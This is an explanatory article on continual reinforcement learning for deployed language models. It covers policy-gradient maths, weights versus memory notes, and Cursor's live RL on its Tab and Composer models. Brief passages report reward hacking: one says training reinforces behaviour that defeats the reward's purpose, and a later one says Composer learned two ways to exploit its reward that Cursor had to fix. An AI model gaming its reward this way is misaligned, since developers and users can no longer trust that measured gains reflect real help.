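# Reinforcement learning as a route to continual adaptation in deployed language models

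## What does it mean for a deployed model to keep learning by reinforcement?

A language model is a neural network that gives every possible next piece of text a probability, based on the text before it. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and software agents on such models. In nearly all of these products, the developer fixes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) after training and before release, and using the model does not change them.

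Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by giving each of its outputs a numerical reward and making highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers already use it in the last stages before release. In principle, they could continue after release with live RL, which repeatedly updates the deployed model using rewards based on what users do with its work.

### From pretraining to a frozen release

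Developers train a model in stages, and each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint (the saved weights). Pretraining raises the probability that the model assigns to each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same objective to a smaller set of example answers, which the model learns to reproduce. RL then trains the model on answers it generates itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives this as the typical order, but *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that real systems often merge, interleave or repeat the stages.

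*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, shows the relative size of the training stages for a recent open model family. The team pretrained its 375-billion-parameter flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion that were more carefully chosen. From that checkpoint, it trained five separate RL experts for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each expert acted in an environment such as a sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user, and an automatic verifier scored the outcome. The team merged the experts' weights into one model, tested it, and used a final round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to close the gaps it found, such as unfamiliar agent formats. RL took 4.7 days, and the final SFT took 8.6 days.

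The flagship model was trained on simulated users before release, but a deployed model normally learns nothing directly from its real users. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes language models as "mostly static artifacts" once deployed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this approach "train-then-fix" and trace it back through the history of RL, where the backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo also stopped learning before they played their human opponents.

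### One update, step by step

In RL terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. Language models are commonly trained with policy-gradient methods, which share a loop described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The current model writes several answers to one prompt, and a scorer gives each answer a reward. This may be a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as a software test, or the output of a reward model, a second network that predicts what people would prefer. The trainer subtracts the average reward for that prompt from each answer's reward to get the answer's advantage. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

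For a group of G answers y₁ … y_G to a prompt x, with rewards r₁ … r_G, the change in the weights θ is:

Δθ = α · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), where Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model gives to answer yᵢ, ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that raises that probability fastest, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The widely used method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The formula here follows a variant that omits this division.

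Suppose a model can give only two answers, "yes" (correct) and "no" (wrong), and a single weight θ sets the probability of "yes" to 1/(1 + e^−θ), which starts at 25%. Four samples give one "yes" and three "no", so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives an advantage of +0.75 for the "yes" and −0.25 for each "no". Raising θ increases the log-probability of "yes" at a rate of 0.75 and lowers that of "no" at a rate of 0.25. Multiplying each advantage by the matching rate gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 for the "yes" and (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625 for each "no", an average of 0.1875 over the four samples. With a learning rate of 1, far larger than anyone would use on a real model, θ moves from −1.10 to −0.91 and the probability of "yes" rises from 25% to about 28.7%.

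If all four samples had been the wrong answer, "no", every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. The same happens when all four answers are correct. The method needs outputs that differ in reward, and it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time.

An answer may run to thousands of tokens, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. When a coding session fails, the update lowers the probability of its sensible steps along with the bad one. Only averaging over many sessions distinguishes sensible steps from bad ones.

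The baseline is also harder to get in live use. In the laboratory, generating four answers to the same prompt takes only computing time. A user normally asks once, gets one answer and moves on, and the developer cannot rerun the exchange. In Behdin and colleagues' formal description of deployment, an agent can never return to a past history. A live system can use a cruder baseline, such as the average reward over a batch of different requests, but then a decent answer to a hard request may look bad.

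### Why an update makes earlier data stale

The formula is correct for on-policy data, meaning outputs from the version of the model that the trainer is about to update. After one step in the example, the model outputs "yes" 28.7% of the time, but the four stored answers come from a version that did so 25% of the time, so they now under-represent "yes".

The trainer can correct for this by weighting each old answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, here about 1.15 for "yes" and 0.95 for "no". This works while the two versions are close, but if they differ too much, the ratios become extreme and a few samples dominate the update. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the method behind much early chatbot training, therefore clips the ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once an answer's ratio has moved past that range in the wanted direction, the answer no longer affects the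 update. Lambert describes one to four steps per batch as common.

Reusing each batch of outputs for more updates can reduce accuracy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter model, with 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch. After 1,600 steps, average accuracy was lower with 16 updates than with 4 for every algorithm tested. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined outright failure in Llama models of one and three billion parameters. The experiments refreshed the copy of the model that writes the answers only once every S updates, and varied both S and the learning rate. The largest stable learning rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/S. Above that limit, reward on the training tasks dropped abruptly. A lower learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse, so a long stretch of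 rising reward did not prove that a run was stable. The exact limits are specific to these small models, trained with plain GRPO and no extra correction for staleness.

A short lag seems harmless. The training system in *DORA* (2026) allows answers to be up to three versions old. In its logs, 58.9% of answers from the current version passed, compared with 55.6% of answers one version old. But harder problems take longer to answer, so more of those answers were still in progress when the weights changed. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap nearly disappeared, so slightly old answers are about as good as new ones. This is weaker evidence of how training on them for a long time affects a model, which Song and colleagues measured.

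Each update to a deployed model makes the user data already collected less useful for training, because users were reacting to an earlier version. The developer therefore has to release the new version, gather fresh reactions and train again quickly, as the coding-tool company Cursor does for its code-completion model. Otherwise, it has to update rarely or rely on corrections that become less effective as the model diverges from the version that produced the data.

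### Three things that go by the name of continual learning

Whether continual learning already exists depends a good deal on which of three things the speaker means.

A developer can release models more often by taking a checkpoint from the middle of a long RL run, adding preference and safety training, and shipping it. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Lambert expects such releases to become normal and to feel like continual learning. He does not count them as continual learning, because the model improves through its developer's continued training, regardless of what its users did. A monthly release trained partly on successful sessions from the previous model comes closer, since experience from use does reach the weights. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* discusses this scheme, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as the example, and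 does not accept it as continual learning either.

Another form, and the usual one for live RL, is a single shared model that changes steadily in response to everyone's use. Pooling gives the developer plenty of data, and improvements prompted by one group of users reach everyone, but so do mistakes and habits that only some users like.

In the remaining sense, a model learns separately for each user or organisation, perhaps through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes while the main model stays fixed. Lambert calls these "n of 1" models and doubts that the big laboratories will hurry to build them, because their economies of scale favour a few models for many people. He is also wary of them when a company owns the learning loop. He compares them to recommendation feeds that learn a viewer's tastes within minutes, and a conversational model would learn from far more intimate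 material.

### When is it right never to stop?

RL researchers studied continual learning long before chatbots. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) reviews the earlier work, much of it called "lifelong" or "non-stationary" RL. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) calls an RL problem continual "if the best agents never stop learning," which is the definition most relevant to deployment.

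A formal definition of continual learning starts with a set of base policies, such as every possible setting of one network's weights. Any learner can then be described as a rule for switching among those policies as experience comes in. A learner is continual relative to that set if it never settles permanently on one base policy, whatever it experiences. A problem is continual if every optimal learner for it is continual. If the base policies are the settings of a network's weights, no fixed setting is optimal in such a problem.

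In their example, Abel and colleagues ran two copies of a simple learning algorithm in a small grid world with ten hidden versions, each with its own best strategy. At every step, the world had a 0.001 chance of switching version, with no signal to the learner. One copy kept a constant step size. The other shrank its steps towards zero, as one would for a fixed problem, and so gradually stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the second copy received less reward, a result they call unsurprising.

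Behdin and colleagues argue that much real deployment poses problems that no fixed policy can master, because code libraries change, goals shift, users make requests that no training set contained, and a system's own outputs alter what people do next. They exempt problems such as checkers, which a program has solved completely. Their best-documented success is not a language model but the matching system at the ride-hailing company Lyft, which kept learning from live outcomes and which Lyft credits with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. The argument is persuasive about what an ideal learner would do, but it doesn't show whether any particular way of updating a large language model beats leaving it unchanged. Behdin and colleagues themselves distinguish continual problems from the methods that try to solve them.

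A looser definition counts any lasting update to a system during deployment as continual learning, whether or not it changes the weights. An assistant that keeps a file of notes between sessions meets this definition. It does not meet the definition of Abel and colleagues if the base policies are weight settings, because the same frozen network reads the notes each time, though it could under a different choice of base policies. The looser usage is common. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing context, the text a model receives as input.

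### Stability and plasticity

Changing a model's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, a long-standing problem in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. A network stores its abilities in shared weights, so a change that helps with a new programming library can also make it worse at tax law. Neural networks have usually had less trouble learning new tasks than retaining old ones, according to *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, and the risk of forgetting is greatest when the new data are unlike the old.

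Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, penalising the model for moving far from its earlier output probabilities, or lowering the learning rate. These methods all keep the model stable by limiting how much it changes, and too strict a limit leaves it unable to learn from new experience. Researchers call a model's remaining ability to learn new things its plasticity, and the trade-off between stability and plasticity the stability–plasticity dilemma. Models seem to forget less when trained with RL than with SFT, apparently because RL changes their output probabilities less.

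A model can also lose plasticity on its own. When the K2 team applied its mathematics RL recipe to its smallest model (0.9 billion parameters), the model's outputs lost their variety, a failure known as entropy collapse. As the two-answer example shows, if every sample is the same, every reward is the same, every advantage is zero, and learning stops. The team avoided this by alternating between mathematics and coding.

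### What live RL has to get right

To keep learning by reinforcement, a deployed model first needs a usable reward. In the laboratory, a verifier can run tests on the model's output, but a live system records only that a user accepted a suggestion, rewrote it, asked again or closed the window, and the developer has to turn that into a number. Training then reinforces any behaviour that raises the number, including behaviour that defeats its purpose, which is called reward hacking.

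The model also has to keep its old abilities, including those that recent users haven't needed and so haven't rewarded. It needs enough data too, and each request yields only one output and one noisy reward, which soon becomes outdated. This may be tolerable for a product with millions of users, but it is a serious obstacle for a model that learns from a single firm.

An ordinary RL run ends, and its developers can then choose the best checkpoint, but live RL continues indefinitely. Each update starts from the model the previous update produced, and users respond to the new behaviour, so the training data change with the model. A method that improves the model slightly in each of the first ten rounds may still fail in the hundredth.

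The remaining condition is oversight. The K2 team could stop, test its merged model, repair it and check its safety before anyone used it. A model that changes every few hours leaves little time for these steps, and Stephanie Chan warned in her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) that many existing techniques for evaluation and alignment assume a single static base model. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", even though their system only matched drivers to riders. They ran extensive experiments, alternating between the old system and the new, before deploying the new one worldwide.

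## Why change the weights when a model can keep notes?

Many of these difficulties disappear if the developer leaves the weights alone and lets the model keep notes. The system can store transcripts of past attempts, a file of lessons, or instructions that it rewrites, and put them in the model's context for the next request. A note takes effect at once, people can read it, and deleting it undoes the lesson. Proponents of live RL therefore have to show that changing the weights teaches a model something that notes cannot.

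### Why a limited agent should not stop learning

Behdin and colleagues base their case on what they call measurable deployment, in which an agent has too little capacity, computing power or time to find the best policy but still receives a trustworthy reward after release. Such an agent can always improve and can use the reward to do so, so freezing it gives up performance it could have gained. A robot vacuum may not meet the reward condition, because its maker can score every run in a factory but gets only occasional feedback from someone's home.

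The first condition draws on Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024), that the world is far more complex than anything an agent inside it can represent. On this view, a model will still need to adapt after release, however long it was trained beforehand.

Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change: shifting surroundings, shifting goals, unfamiliar situations and the agent's own effect on the world. These apply well beyond language models. For instance, each match that Lyft's system makes moves a driver and changes which matches are available next. Unfamiliar situations include rare disasters that an agent has wrongly learned to treat as impossible.

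Periodic retraining already deals with some of this. Behdin and colleagues accept it as a form of adaptation, but object that people usually decide when to retrain and on what, so performance declines until someone intervenes. They answer the objection that a thoroughly tested, fixed model is safer by arguing that a fixed model also becomes unsafe as the world changes around it. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that a self-updating model carries less risk. They concede that their argument does not apply when rewards are sparse or unreliable.

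They also concede that a model could in principle learn through its context, since its behaviour depends on what it has read as well as on its weights. They leave open whether a finite context can support exploration and credit assignment (working out which action earned the reward). Their argument therefore establishes that an agent needs to keep adapting, but not where it should store what it learns. The same is true of *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), in which David Silver and Richard Sutton expect agents to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world instead of from human data.

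### Skills that nobody can rehearse

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a more specific reason for learning in deployment. RL before release works best when thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical environments that reset afterwards. Coding suits this, because a developer can copy a software repository into any number of containers. Models have improved more slowly at operating ordinary websites, even though success there is also easy to check. Patel thinks this is partly because Amazon, for example, would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers can build replicas of popular sites, and he expects rapid progress once AI can build them cheaply.

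Nobody can build a replica in which a model could practise starting a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. Each attempt happens in the real world and may take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to see whether that decision mattered. Patel concludes that models can learn such skills only from scarce real experience, which they get in deployment. He estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computing power goes to serving users, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the model.

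Patel doubts that notes can teach a skill. He compares the approach to a saxophone class in which each student tries the instrument once, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to another beginner. Notes also take up memory. In Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, each token in the context occupies 320 kilobytes of working memory, while the weights have about 0.075 bits of capacity for each token of pretraining text. Patel thinks this compression, a factor of about 35 million, helps a model generalise, though he also mentions methods that successfully reduce the memory context needs.

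Patel himself says that weight updates need far more examples than learning in context does. So weight updates are least effective with the scarce experience that makes deployment valuable. He hopes that self-distillation, or practice in simulations the model builds for itself, will close the gap with in-context learning.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

Patel describes the opposing position as the big labs' main research bet. A model that has practised millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments should learn to plan, recover from errors and pick up new information, and could then do the same in a field it never trained on. The training is inefficient, but the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The user's concern is how quickly the model learns within a session, and that has been improving. Employers often say that a new employee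 takes six months to become useful. If a context window could hold six months of work, the model could learn the job there without any change to its weights.

Results from web browsing support part of this. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-examined agents that write lessons after each task and consult them later. On 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites, Gemini 2.5 Pro had earlier completed 46.7% without memory and 53.9% with a memory system called ReasoningBank. A newer agent based on GPT-5-mini completed 55.3% without memory. Better general training and a better program around the model had together improved results as much as adding memory had. However, WebArena is a simulator that can be reset, so these results provide little evidence about Patel's hardest examples.

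Keeping notes is also cheaper than retraining. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* that retraining a language model after every session would be prohibitively expensive, and that fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions can erode its general abilities. An agent that rewrites its own instructions avoids both problems, and its developer can find and correct a wrong lesson in those instructions.

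Patel doubts that generalisation will extend that far. He quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. Patel asks how office tasks would prepare a model to build a business if practice on short tasks does not carry over to long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark and calls the matter an open empirical question.

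### Learning one's way around

The most direct comparison of weights and notes on the same work comes from *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026). The study tested Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on four streams of related tasks: 22 bug reports from one software library, 21 file-handling tasks in a simulated suite of apps, 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to one database. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task before learning from it, and only those attempts counted towards its score. Any gain therefore had to come from earlier tasks in the stream.

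One version of the agent replayed transcripts of its earlier attempts in its context, another used GRPO to train an adapter on them, and a third did both. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over five task orders. Its context columns use the rule for selecting transcripts that had the best average, which kept one successful attempt per task until the space ran out.

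| Environment | No learning | GRPO only | Context only | Context and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| File handling | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Mean | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Agents given old transcripts in context did much better than agents trained with GRPO on every task except the database, where the two performed equally well. Judging from the agents' logs, this was probably because the transcripts reduced unnecessary exploration. An agent with transcripts soon stopped looking up how each app worked, because it could already see a working procedure. It also searched the code less and surveyed fewer rooms in the laboratory. GRPO raises the probability of every action in a successful attempt, including exploration, so agents trained with it kept exploring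 nearly as much as before.

Transcripts also led the agent to skip checks it still needed. On the database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. With GRPO added, the agent went back to running queries while keeping most of the time it had saved elsewhere. In one file-handling task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill equally between four people. In one attempt with context alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted. With both kinds of learning, it worked out $29.75, read back its payment requests and then submitted. It succeeded in all 16 attempts at this task with both kinds of learning, compared with 10 of 16 with context alone.

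So RL can correct how an agent uses its notes, but the average benefit was modest. RL added 2.2 points to the best context method, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 on the two averages, and it lowered success at file handling. Across the four rules for selecting transcripts, the gain ranged from 1.1 to 6.3 points. Mirtaheri and colleagues also caution that they have not shown that the extra checking caused the extra successes. GRPO compared 16 automatically graded attempts at every task, each in a fresh copy of the environment, a setup that a live product can rarely provide.

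### Learning to hold firm

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) came closer to live conditions in *CLaaS* (continual learning as a service) and got the opposite result. Their system stores each conversation with its reward in a buffer. While the model continues to answer requests, a separate process samples from the buffer, trains an adapter on those samples and loads the new adapter into the running model. Each scenario occurs only once, which rules out GRPO, so the experiments used methods that can learn from a single answer.

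Qwen3-8B had to follow several complex rules in its instructions while another model tried to get it to break them, adjusting its approach as Qwen3-8B improved. The test used 100 scenarios in five batches of 20. Without learning, Qwen3-8B followed its rules 27.2% of the time across all the scenarios. Adding examples from earlier scenarios to its context did not help, and the rate was 24.1%. Training the adapter raised the rate to 49.0% with PPO and 75.2% with self-distillation. The improvement carried over to batches the model had not yet seen, where the rate was 28.3% with context, 37.6% with PPO and 61.2% with self-distillation.

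A likely explanation is that the model already had the rules it needed but did not reliably follow them under pressure, and that a transcript of an earlier attack does not correct this. Fallah and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they studied only one task, with one small model and an automatic verifier.

The results also depended on reusing old data. With REINFORCE++, another policy-gradient method, keeping each conversation in the buffer for up to 25 updates improved performance, but keeping it longer made training collapse. With self-distillation, training remained stable at up to 50 updates. In the experiments of Mirtaheri and colleagues, however, self-distillation without context lowered average success from 28.8% to 27.1%, so a method that does very well on one kind of task can fail to help on another.

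### Reinforcement without changing any weights

An agent can also use past rewards to adjust its choices directly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call their version JitRL. After each episode, a language model scores every step for how much it helped. The system turns these scores into a return for each action (its own score plus a discounted sum of the later ones) and stores the situation, the action and the return. When the agent next has to act, the system retrieves the most similar past situations and calculates:

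- V(s), the average return across those situations
- Q(s, a), the average return in the ones where the agent took action a
- Â(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the estimated advantage of that action

It then adds the advantage to the model's logit for the action, which is the raw score that determines its probability:

z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + β · Â(s, a)

Here z is the frozen model's logit and β sets how strongly memory counts. An action the agent has not tried in similar situations sometimes gets a bonus to encourage exploration. Li and colleagues prove that the new probabilities exactly solve a standard RL problem, that of maximising the expected advantage minus a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence from the frozen model. Ordinary RL with such a penalty moves towards this kind of solution through many small changes to the weights, whereas JitRL calculates it afresh for each situation, using estimates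 whose accuracy is limited by its memories.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to find customer reviews in a shop's administration pages. The frozen model gave "Catalog" a logit of 0.90 and "Marketing" 0.70. In earlier episodes the reviews had been under "Marketing", so the adjustment lowered the logit for "Catalog" to 0.40 and raised the one for "Marketing" to 1.40. If these were the only options, the probability of choosing "Marketing" would rise from 45% to 73%.

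The paper's headline comparison overstates JitRL's advantage because the two methods used different models. JitRL, which relies on memory, completed 60.0% of a set of WebArena tasks using Gemini 2.5 Flash, while WebRL, which trains the weights, completed 46.1% using a version of Llama 3.1. When both used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the same large set of practice tasks, WebRL led by 46.1% to 40.9%, though it cost about $9,900 to train, compared with $200 for JitRL. When both started without practice, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and five tries at each task, JitRL led by 33.0% to 27.3%.

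The difference in data can be large. With Qwen3-32B on the text adventure game Zork 1, JitRL averaged 42.1 points over its first 50 games. The best of seven GRPO configurations used 3,200 games to reach an average of 40.7.

Most of JitRL's benefit seems to come from having the memories, not from how they are used. On WebArena's administration tasks, the unassisted agent succeeded 39.5% of the time. Pasting the retrieved memories into the prompt raised this to 48.4%, and using them to adjust the logits instead raised it to 52.3%. The method takes little compute, but it can only help the model choose better among actions it would already propose. Li and colleagues also expect it to struggle where text describes a situation poorly, as with a chess position.

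### Notes go wrong too

The experiments so far used fairly small models, or older ones. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026, in six fields that included database queries, sales forecasting and poker. Each task contained hidden regularities that an agent could find only through experience. To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system with and without its accumulated experience, and measured:

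normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, achieved 25.4%. More elaborate memory rarely helped. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its plain history but only 8.6% with ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much to run. In the database task, the names and formats of tables changed halfway through, and models often kept relying on mistaken early assumptions even when the feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that updates weights. The scores they report are far below the maximum, but nobody yet knows how much of that gap RL could close, and some of it may be beyond any learner.

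An agent can forget even when its weights are frozen. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on sequences of tasks in which the kind of task changed without warning. In one sequence, the first block of tasks required the agent to ask users for missing details. The second block supplied all the details and penalized unnecessary questions. GEPA, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions, raised success on the first kind of task by 15.5 points. By the end of the second block, the agent had lost 13 of those points because new instructions had displaced the old ones. Across four such sequences, the three methods tested finished between 1.4 and 3.7 points ahead of an agent that had learned nothing.

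The order of tasks also matters. Ye and colleagues found that ReasoningBank raised GPT-5-mini's success on WebArena by 1.5 points, a statistically insignificant gain, when tasks came in the benchmark's usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard. When they shuffled the tasks, the agent did 4.5 points worse than with no memory. Some of its notes contained advice to use a programming interface in an environment that offered only a browser. Clearer instructions and more feedback recovered 31% of the loss. The shuffled result is the better guide to deployment because users do not arrange their requests from easy to hard.

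### Which lessons belong in the weights?

Keeping facts in the notes and skills in the weights fits both the agent that learned its way around an app from transcripts and the model that was trained to resist manipulation. It fits less neatly with the comparison by Harrington and colleagues, which ran eight methods through the same sequences with Qwen3-8B.

GEPA learned the most about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, as the rule predicts. But its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 (on a scale from 0 to 1), because its edits also disturbed old knowledge. A form of self-distillation that pulls the model towards its own earlier outputs fell further on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO made the largest single gain of any weight-updating method, 6.2 points after the second copy, and was the only one that did not lose old knowledge as it learned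 new facts. So RL can revise facts, at least when a grader has the right answers.

GRPO did badly in another test, where the signal was weak. The model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days, and it trained on one year of reports after another. GRPO's accuracy fell on both past and future years, apparently because noisy rewards reinforced wrong answers. The prompt-based methods also found nothing that helped with later years. The self-distillation method that had damaged old facts did best, with about 62% accuracy on future years, compared with about 50% for guessing. GRPO's failure is discouraging for live RL, where rewards are usually noisy.

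Skills do not always require RL either. Harrington and colleagues tested models in a simulated Gmail account on chains of tasks in which each step depended on the last, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A written playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised training on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised an eight-billion-parameter model's success from zero to 40.0%. Both approaches worked without RL, but the different model sizes rule out a direct comparison between them.

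Notes are the better first choice in a stable environment with reusable procedures. The case for weight updates is stronger when a model must change a tendency that examples do not shift, or when it has a lot of well-graded practice. Using both is most promising where notes reduce the agent's need to explore but make it more likely to skip checks.

All of these tests are short compared with a real deployment. Mirtaheri and colleagues used 109 tasks in total, Fallah and colleagues used 100 scenarios, and the sequences in Continual Learning Bench run to tens of tasks. Patel's argument for changing the weights is about months of experience that no longer fit in the context. In the direct comparison of context and GRPO, GRPO matched context only on the database stream, which was the longest at 44 tasks. That may be a coincidence, since the database stream differed from the others in more than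 length, and only much longer streams could settle the question.

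## What happened when Cursor trained on its users' behaviour?

Commercial coding tools generate far more experience than any of these experiments did. Cursor has described live RL on two of the models in its code editor: Tab, which completes code as a programmer types, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests. Its two accounts are the clearest public evidence of live RL in a language-model product.

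### How Tab learns when to stay silent

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit. If it is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, and sometimes the code doesn't indicate what the programmer will do next, so Tab has to learn when to suggest nothing. In 2022, GitHub's rival assistant, Copilot, used a separate small model for this. The model used 11 features to score each situation, including the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Cursor instead used a policy-gradient method to train Tab itself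 to make this decision, since Tab already had a much richer representation of the code.

At each step, Tab's action is either a particular suggestion or silence. In the example that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of +0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

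If a suggestion has a 20% chance of acceptance, its expected reward is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so showing nothing is better. At 40%, the expected reward is 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15, so Tab should make the suggestion. The two options are equally good at 25%.

The threshold depends on how the developer weighs an interruption against a useful suggestion. Here, the penalty for a rejection is a third of the reward for an acceptance. Rewards of +0.85 and −0.15 would lower the threshold to 15%, and Tab would interrupt more often. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, because it also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

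Tab can learn from a single reaction to each suggestion, whereas GRPO needs a group of answers to the same prompt. Each reaction carries little information, but Tab gets many of them. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update, which is short enough to keep the data on-policy. If requests arrived evenly through the day, Cursor would receive 25 to 33 million in that time, though not all of them would lead to a suggestion.

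This reward is zero whenever Tab makes no suggestion, whether or not the user would have welcomed one, so Tab learns nothing from the suggestions it withholds. It has to keep making some doubtful suggestions so that users' responses can show whether they now want them.

### Fewer interruptions, about as many acceptances

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the same number of requests, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

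Cursor did not publish the original accept rate, but suppose that users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions. Users would accept about 30 of these and reject 49, compared with 70 before, so the benefit was fewer interruptions.

If a perfect filter on the old model had removed 21 of every 100 suggestions, all of them ones that users would have rejected, the accept rate would have risen by 27%, almost as much as it did with the new model. No real filter is perfect, so Tab probably also learned to make somewhat better suggestions. Cursor did not report a comparison with a filter like Copilot's, which would have shown how much live RL added.

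The accept rate can also mislead. Cognition, which owns the competing editor Windsurf, points out that a developer can raise it by making the model suggest less. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* proposes a different goal, the total amount of code that the model writes or deletes for the user. Cognition held the frequency of predictions constant and reported an average of 54% more characters per prediction at the same accept rate. Cursor's figures count suggestions but don't measure their length.

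Cognition also found that users disagreed about what they wanted. Some called a model "too aggressive" while others found the same model not bold enough, so Windsurf now lets each user choose how aggressive the model should be. A single reward, like the one in Cursor's example, sets the same threshold for everyone.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer reads files, runs terminal commands and edits code in response to a request. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained in March 2026, it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person directing the agent. Live RL avoids the problem by using real people. Each cycle has four steps:

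1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor's data systems convert those responses into rewards.
3. The trainer updates all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed is possible only because most requests are short and users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Even with fresh data, the reward is noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make training harder and to increase the risk that it pushes a behaviour past the point where it helps.

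Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The tests ran in Auto, the setting where Cursor chooses the model. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%. Cursor also had to fix two ways Composer had learned to exploit its reward.

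### How much the Composer results prove

All three measures improved, but the gains in quality are small, and outsiders cannot check them. Cursor did not publish the starting rates, the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error. It also did not say how many live updates separated the versions it compared, so readers cannot work out the gain per update. The 2.28% rise in edits that stayed in the code is relative, so if 80% had stayed before, about 82% would stay after.

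A reward based on users' reactions within an hour can reflect whether an edit looks right and works at first, but not whether it makes the program harder to maintain a year later. Jackson and colleagues do not say how long an edit had to survive to count as persistent. They expect future agents to work for hours before the user returns, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, because the user would be judging finished work.

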